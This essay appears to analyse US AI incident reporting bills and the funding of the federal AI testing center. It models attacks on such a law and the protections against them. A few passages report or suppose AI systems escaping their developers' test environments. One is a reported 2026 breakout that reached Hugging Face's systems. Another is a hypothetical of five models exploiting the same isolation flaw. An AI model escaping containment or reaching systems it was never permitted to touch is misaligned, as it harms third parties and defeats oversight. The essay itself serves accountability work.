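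Such a rule discourages Congress from authorizing far more than it will provide, as Congress did for online government services. But here the ceiling kept the authorized sum below both the president's request and the Institute for Progress's estimate of the cost of even a limited center. Congress could still provide more in the final spending law, since the House usually waives objections to spending above an authorized level.

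The bill also kept a cap of 15 on the technical experts the center could hire outside the normal hiring and pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte offered an amendment to lift the cap, then withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, withdrew an amendment on repaying loans. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, after adding work on AI agents and on AI systems that do AI research.

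AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after the committee vote. Like the incident reporting bills, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million, move the center out of NIST and have it license the private auditors of AI companies. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense departments, which have more experience with national security. The committee's bill would only permit the secretary to study moving it within the Commerce Department.

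### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. ABC News put the American center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer reported that the British institute has almost six times the American center's funding. The ratios differ because ABC News counted only the American center's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer added half the loan, for a total of $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

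The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it gave testing the same share of its budget as Britain does. That looks too high, because US federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, which would give about $350 million. Even so, the institute estimates that a full American center would cost $84 million, about what Britain, a much smaller country, already spends.

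The British institute has more than three times the American center's staff, but its legal position is no stronger. Ministers set it up in 2023 inside the government's science department, without an act of Parliament, and changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025. It has no direct regulatory powers either, and relies on companies to give it access. A British government that disliked its findings could do much of what the American administration did.

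The institute's advantage has been political support. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025.

The British institute's findings also reach the public. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from the American center. The center may have told companies about problems privately, so this is only weak evidence about the quality of its tests. Transformer describes the center's technical staff as among the best in Washington. But outsiders can judge the British work and not the work the American center has done since June.

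### Secrecy, closeness and private money

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. A report on how a model broke into a network, or on which safeguard failed, could help an attacker before the developer fixes the problem. Companies may also share more with a tester that promises confidentiality, and some tests of whether a model can help with weapons rely on classified information.

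These reasons justify withholding details, but they are less convincing as grounds for publishing nothing, since the center could release a summary or wait until the developer has fixed a flaw. The president's own budget request also treats publication as part of the center's job. It includes $5 million for research and published evaluations, and sets a target of eight published reports on advanced models in 2027, rising to 12 in 2029. Without the increase, NIST would aim for four in 2027. If the halt continues, the center will miss even the lower target.

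Some argue that working closely with the White House could bring the center more prominence and money. The British institute's links to the prime minister support this, as does the American center's small role in the Mythos decision, when it had few links to the White House. Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the president or the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope is to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" doing such work.

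The center could have both access to the White House and some protection against changes to its findings. The act would provide the access by having the director advise the White House openly. A duty to publish, which the act lacks, would make the findings harder to alter. An informal arrangement offers access without that protection, and so far it has not brought more money.

Private donors could fill part of the gap. The EPIC Act, introduced in the last Congress and again in this one, would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation. The foundation could take money from companies and charities to fund work NIST cannot easily do itself, such as large fellowship programs. Congress has created similar foundations for the CDC and the NIH. The Institute for Progress supports the idea but thinks the center would still need appropriations for its core work.

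The obvious risk is that AI companies would help pay for tests of their own models. In 2018 the NIH shut down a $100 million trial of moderate drinking after finding that its staff had sought money for it from alcohol companies, which were contributing through the NIH's foundation. Even sound results from the trial would have been hard to trust. A compulsory fee, like the one New York will charge AI developers, carries less of this risk, because a company cannot withhold the money after an unwelcome finding. A foundation would be safer if it published every gift and could not accept money for testing from developers or their investors.

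OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more funding and support. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories, including universities, software companies and a trade association, asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and the center. Developers benefit from a well-funded government tester because they can cite its results when customers or foreign governments ask whether a model is safe. They therefore have a reason to defend its budget, but less reason to insist that it publish results that embarrass them.

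## Testing an AI incident reporting law against each kind of attack

The older cases make it possible to test an AI incident reporting law before anyone passes it. Take a simple law with four provisions:

- Any company that trains an AI model with more than 10^26 operations must report a serious incident or near miss within 72 hours.
- The reports go to one office in the Commerce Department.
- The office keeps them in one database, and its director may publish what they show.
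- Congress funds the office in each year's spending law.

The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) comes close to this, with no funding clause and no duty to publish. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) looks for an official channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, arrangements for sharing reports or telling the public, and published records of incidents that officials have handled. The simple law would provide the first three and leave the other two to the director.

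### Seven attacks on the simple law

| Attack | What stops | What continues | When outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider against "promoting AI regulation" | Studies of which safeguards fail, then most publication | Filing and storage | The clause at once; the missing studies after years |
| Rider against combining company reports | Finding one flaw behind several companies' incidents | Filing; examining reports one at a time | The clause at once; a missed pattern perhaps never |
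| Exemption for internal testing | Reports on failures during developers' own tests | Reports on models in public use | The clause at once; a hidden incident only if a victim or employee speaks |
| Zero funding | Reading, analysis and publication | The companies' duty to file | Within days |
| Flat funding | Little at first, later the examination of most reports | Filing and simple counts | Several years, if ever |
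| Executive halt to publication | Public access | Filing and internal analysis | Months, or never if the office had no regular schedule |
| Preemption of state duties | Reports to California, New York and Illinois | The federal channel | At once |

A report that a model escaped because its developer skipped a safeguard would help anyone arguing to make that safeguard compulsory. Under a ban on promoting regulation, a cautious director would withhold the report, much as the CDC backed away from gun studies. Officials sometimes give up more than a rider requires. Copeland notes that in 2001 the National Park Service dropped parts of a snowmobile rule "to avoid any questions about consistency" with a rider. Because the simple law makes publication optional, the public could not tell whether an agency that published little was withholding reports or had few incidents to report.

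A ban on combining reports would hide shared causes. Suppose five developers isolate their test environments with the same software, and at each company a model escapes through the same flaw. Each company files one report, and only someone who compares the five would find the flaw. This ban would do less harm than ATF's at first, because staff can remember what a handful of companies told them. The harm would grow with the number of reports.

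Flat funding can have the same effect without any clause. In the earlier example, an office with a flat $10 million could examine only 2.6 percent of its reports after five years. If it picks them at random, the chance that it examines at least two of the five linked reports is:

1 − 0.974^5 − 5 × 0.026 × 0.974^4 ≈ 0.6%

The two subtracted terms are the chance of examining none of the five and the chance of examining exactly one. Software that matched all incoming reports would do much better, as long as companies described their incidents in similar terms.

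The exemption for internal testing would probably hide the most serious incidents. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's test environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch," according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The public first heard about the incident from a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It published its account five days before the developer did, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, or had kept quiet, the public might never have learned of it.

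H.R. 9477 has a much narrower exemption. It excuses a model's behavior only if a test designed to provoke that behavior was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate what a deployed model would do. The bill also covers serious dangers that a company escaped by luck. But a lawmaker could extend the exemption to all internal testing by deleting a few words, and the change would look like a drafting correction.

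An executive halt is the easiest attack, since it needs no vote and no published text. Members of Congress took about two months to start asking why the federal testing center had stopped publishing, and that center had a record of publishing. They might never ask about a new office without one. The executive branch can also close a body that has no statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, began in 2022 under an executive order. A departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, during its investigation of a breach of telephone companies. A statute would protect the simple law's office from being closed this way, but it would not protect the office's publications.

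Preemption does little visible harm while the federal office works, but if the office later fails, the states can no longer fill in. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the bill's preemption clause, which covers incident reporting. The Canary Institute's essay notes that nothing ties this clause to the bill's federal duties. If a court struck down the federal reporting rules, the states still could not impose their own. One added sentence tying the clause to those duties would fix this.

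In 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball drafted a model statute that would leave states their authority over how people use AI but not over its development. He argued that a patchwork of state rules burdens startups in particular. His argument supports having one set of rules, but more than one government could still hold copies of the reports.

### Charging developers for the office

The first protection is an assessment. Suppose the office can bill developers for its costs in proportion to their revenue and spend the money without an annual vote:

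developer's bill = office budget × developer's revenue ÷ revenue of all covered developers

Take an office budget of $20 million and five invented companies.

| Developer | Total revenue | Bill based on total revenue | AI revenue | Bill based on AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a conglomerate | $425 billion | $17.0 million | $25 billion | $5.0 million |
| B | $40 billion | $1.6 million | $40 billion | $8.0 million |
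| C | $25 billion | $1.0 million | $25 billion | $5.0 million |
| D | $9 billion | $0.36 million | $9 billion | $1.8 million |
| E | $1 billion | $0.04 million | $1 billion | $0.2 million |
| Total | $500 billion | $20.0 million | $100 billion | $20.0 million |

If the law counts all revenue, Company A pays 85 percent of the budget, although most of its business has nothing to do with AI. If the law counts only AI revenue, every company pays 0.02 percent of that revenue, but A's accountants will have some say over what counts as AI revenue.

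Either way, the office depends on very few payers. If A stopped training large models, the other four would have to cover the whole $20 million, and B's bill would rise to $10.7 million. The office therefore has a reason not to upset A. FDA, by contrast, collects fees from many manufacturers.

The companies could still afford a larger office. The $100 million a year that Kelley reports for the federal testing center in the Great American AI Act draft is 0.1 percent of the five companies' AI revenue. Examining every report in the fifth year of the earlier example would cost $389 million, or about 0.4 percent. Companies would lobby hard against an assessment that grew so quickly, and Congress would probably cap it. An assessment therefore protects the office well against zero funding but only partly against flat funding.

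The law also needs a minimum budget that rises with federal pay. The consumer finance bureau and the Office of Financial Research both shrank under leaders who asked for less money, and companies are unlikely to object to being charged too little.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a fee that covers only the cost of registering large developers, not of handling incident reports, which come under other subsections. The Canary Institute's essay notes that the bill also appropriates no money, so the new office could lack the funds to read the reports it receives. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, a proposal on a policy site, would instead create a self-funded commission of seven members serving fourteen-year terms. Long terms protect officials less than they used to, because the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026.

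The main drawbacks of an assessment are that the companies may capture the office and that accountability weakens, since the appropriations committees lose their yearly review. But careful companies have a reason to support an honest office. Basu's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database. McGregor thinks that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

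### Publication on a date, and the right to demand it

The law could also replace "may publish" with a duty to publish by a set date. For example, the office would have to publish by March 1 each year how many reports it received, how many it examined, and what it concluded in each closed case. If the executive halted publication, it would then break the law on a date known in advance. The number of reports examined would also show the effect of a flat budget, which the number received hides.

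The FRONTIER Act sets a date, January 1, 2028, and requires a report every year after that. But the report goes to Congress and the president, contains only anonymous totals, and does not have to be published.

The law could limit the security risk of publication by letting the office withhold a case until the developer has fixed the flaw, for up to perhaps 180 days. Anonymity is harder to arrange. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, recommends replacing narrative with standard categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. If the office receives 30 reports in a year and sorts them into ten categories, the average category holds three, and a knowledgeable reader could guess which company each report came from. With three categories the average would be ten, but readers would learn very little about what went wrong.

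A right to sue is useful only alongside a duty like this one, because courts can rarely review how an agency uses a discretionary power. Plaintiffs would also have to show that the office's failure harmed them. The statute could make that easier by requiring the office to warn businesses that run the affected models, since a business that wasn't warned has a concrete injury. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section lets federal and state attorneys general sue developers but gives nobody a matching right to sue the office.

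Lawsuits are slow and take up staff time, and companies can use them to keep reports secret, as one company did with the product complaints database.

### Putting the reports somewhere else

The next protection is to send reports to an independent host that has no power to punish anyone. In its *Policy Recommendations* for the Congress that began in January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a voluntary reporting hub where developers, researchers and whistleblowers could share incidents confidentially. ARI argued that a statutory mandate and federal funding would give people confidence that the hub would last. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a similar hub, probably run by NIST and modeled on the reporting systems for aviation, cybersecurity and drugs.

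The statutory mandate is a good idea, as the loss of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows. But NIST is a poor choice of host because it is part of the Commerce Department and houses the testing center that the administration stopped from publishing. The administration could give the hub the same order. A nonprofit or university with a long contract would be harder to halt, although it could lose the contract and would not be accountable to voters.

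The host also needs more than one kind of reporter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It cites evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines. People also often catch incidents that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

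Employees are the only likely source of information about incidents in a developer's own tests. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report confidentially, but according to the Canary Institute's essay, the bill's sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their earlier draft. An employee could therefore lose their job for reporting an incident.

According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, companies may report less if they fear exposing their trade secrets. The paper offers European aviation rules as a counterexample, because they make reporting compulsory but remove identifying details and avoid punishing the people who report. H.R. 9477's limits on using a report against the company that filed it serve the same purpose, and would still let governments use the report to respond to a danger.

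Sending copies of incident reports to more than one government is the best protection against preemption. The FRONTIER Act would override the states' own reporting laws but let state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal incident reports. However, the Commerce Department would write the rules for opting in, and the states would stop receiving reports if the federal reporting duty ended. A stronger law would make each developer send its reports directly to the federal office, every state that asks, and partner governments abroad, and would let the states' own reporting duties take effect again if the federal one ended.

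Every extra recipient of incident reports is another target for hackers and another possible source of leaks. Duplicate filing is a smaller problem. A developer with 40 incidents a year and five recipients would make 200 submissions, but would write only 40 reports if all five accepted the same form. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that could be a starting point for that form.

As a last protection, the law could say that collecting, analyzing or publishing incident data, including findings about which safeguards failed, does not count as promoting or advocating regulation. Putting this definition in the statute would carry more weight with the office's lawyers than a statement like the one Congress approved on gun research in 2018. It would not remove the threat of a budget cut, so the office would still need the assessment. It would also make it harder for Congress to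 stop an office that used its publications to campaign for regulation.

### The attacks repeated

Each column in this table adds one protection to those on its left. "Heavy" means the attack achieves most of its purpose. "Partial" means some information survives or the loss becomes obvious on a known date. "Light" means most of the information still gets out, though perhaps late. The ratings are judgments based on a few older cases.

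| Attack | Simple law | + assessment | + dated duty to publish | + right to sue | + independent host | + copies | + advocacy clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on "promoting AI regulation" | Heavy | Heavy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Light |
| Ban on combining reports | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Partial | Light | Light |
| Internal testing exemption | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
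| Zero funding | Heavy | Light | Light | Light | Light | Light | Light |
| Flat funding | Heavy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Executive halt to publication | Heavy | Heavy | Partial | Light | Light | Light | Light |
| Preemption of state duties | Heavy | Heavy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Light | Light |

None of the six protections helps with the internal testing exemption, because they all apply only to reports that exist. The only defenses are narrow wording in the statute, protection for employees who speak up, and a second source of information. The FRONTIER Act would provide such a source by requiring large developers to send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. If Congress exempted internal incidents but left the summaries in place, officials would at least learn that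 a company was worried.

Requiring publication by a set date is probably the best value, because it improves the results in three rows of the table and costs little compared with a new host. An assessment protects best against budget cuts but doesn't protect against a hostile director.

The ratings also cover only one attack at a time. Preemption followed by zero funding would be much worse than either alone, because companies would still owe reports to a federal office with no staff, and the states could not step in. Other recipients would get copies of the reports only if companies sent them directly, since the federal office could not forward them.

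### How AI differs from guns, chemicals and aviation

The Canary Institute's essay estimates that the FRONTIER Act's top tier covers only about five companies. Having so few makes reports hard to anonymize, but it also lets an office telephone every company and ask whether anything has gone wrong, which ATF cannot do with tens of thousands of gun dealers.

Developers also usually own the logs that explain an AI incident, and nobody else can reconstruct them later. When the CDC cut back on gun research, by contrast, researchers could still work from death certificates and state records. The power to demand documents therefore matters more for AI incidents than it did in the older cases. According to the Canary Institute's essay, the FRONTIER Act, unlike H.R. 9477, would give its incident office no subpoena power, so the office would have to rely on what developers volunteered.

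Definitions go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues note that a technology-based classification written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other." Lawmakers also revise them. New York's original act tied incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the state adopted California's definition before the act took effect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that disagreements over definitions may seem small but have often delayed legislation.

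Vague definitions can leave incidents unreported even when nobody is attacking the reporting system. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes two cases from 2026. OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the legal duty to report may be part of the reason.

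Letting officials update the definitions would help, but they could also use that power to shrink the system. H.R. 9477 would let the commerce secretary add new kinds of reportable incident by rule, but the secretary could also keep the list of covered models very short. The FRONTIER Act would let its under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would remove companies from the system. The bill's summary mentions no power to lower them. The Canary Institute instead recommends allowing the computing threshold to fall, so that the office can keep up as training becomes more efficient.

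### What a later Congress can undo

No legislature can bind its successors. Congress could pass a law with all six protections and repeal it two years later, or override any part of it in a spending bill with a clause beginning "notwithstanding any other provision of law." The assessment is also vulnerable because the Senate can change a funding formula by a simple majority in a budget bill, as it did to the consumer finance bureau.

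Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan to introduce many AI bills, after a Republican Congress that declined to pass restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The new Congress could pass a reporting law, which would also have to survive later elections.

Good design makes a reversal harder and easier to see. Under the simple law, an administration could stop the reports by telling the office's director not to publish. Under the protected version, opponents would have to repeal the assessment, cancel the publication date, end the host's role and stop the companies from sending copies. Most of those steps would require votes on published text, and the states, companies and researchers who use the reports would have time to object. Even if the opponents won, they could not easily recover the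 copies that other governments already held, whereas Quebec lost its gun records because the federal government had the only set.
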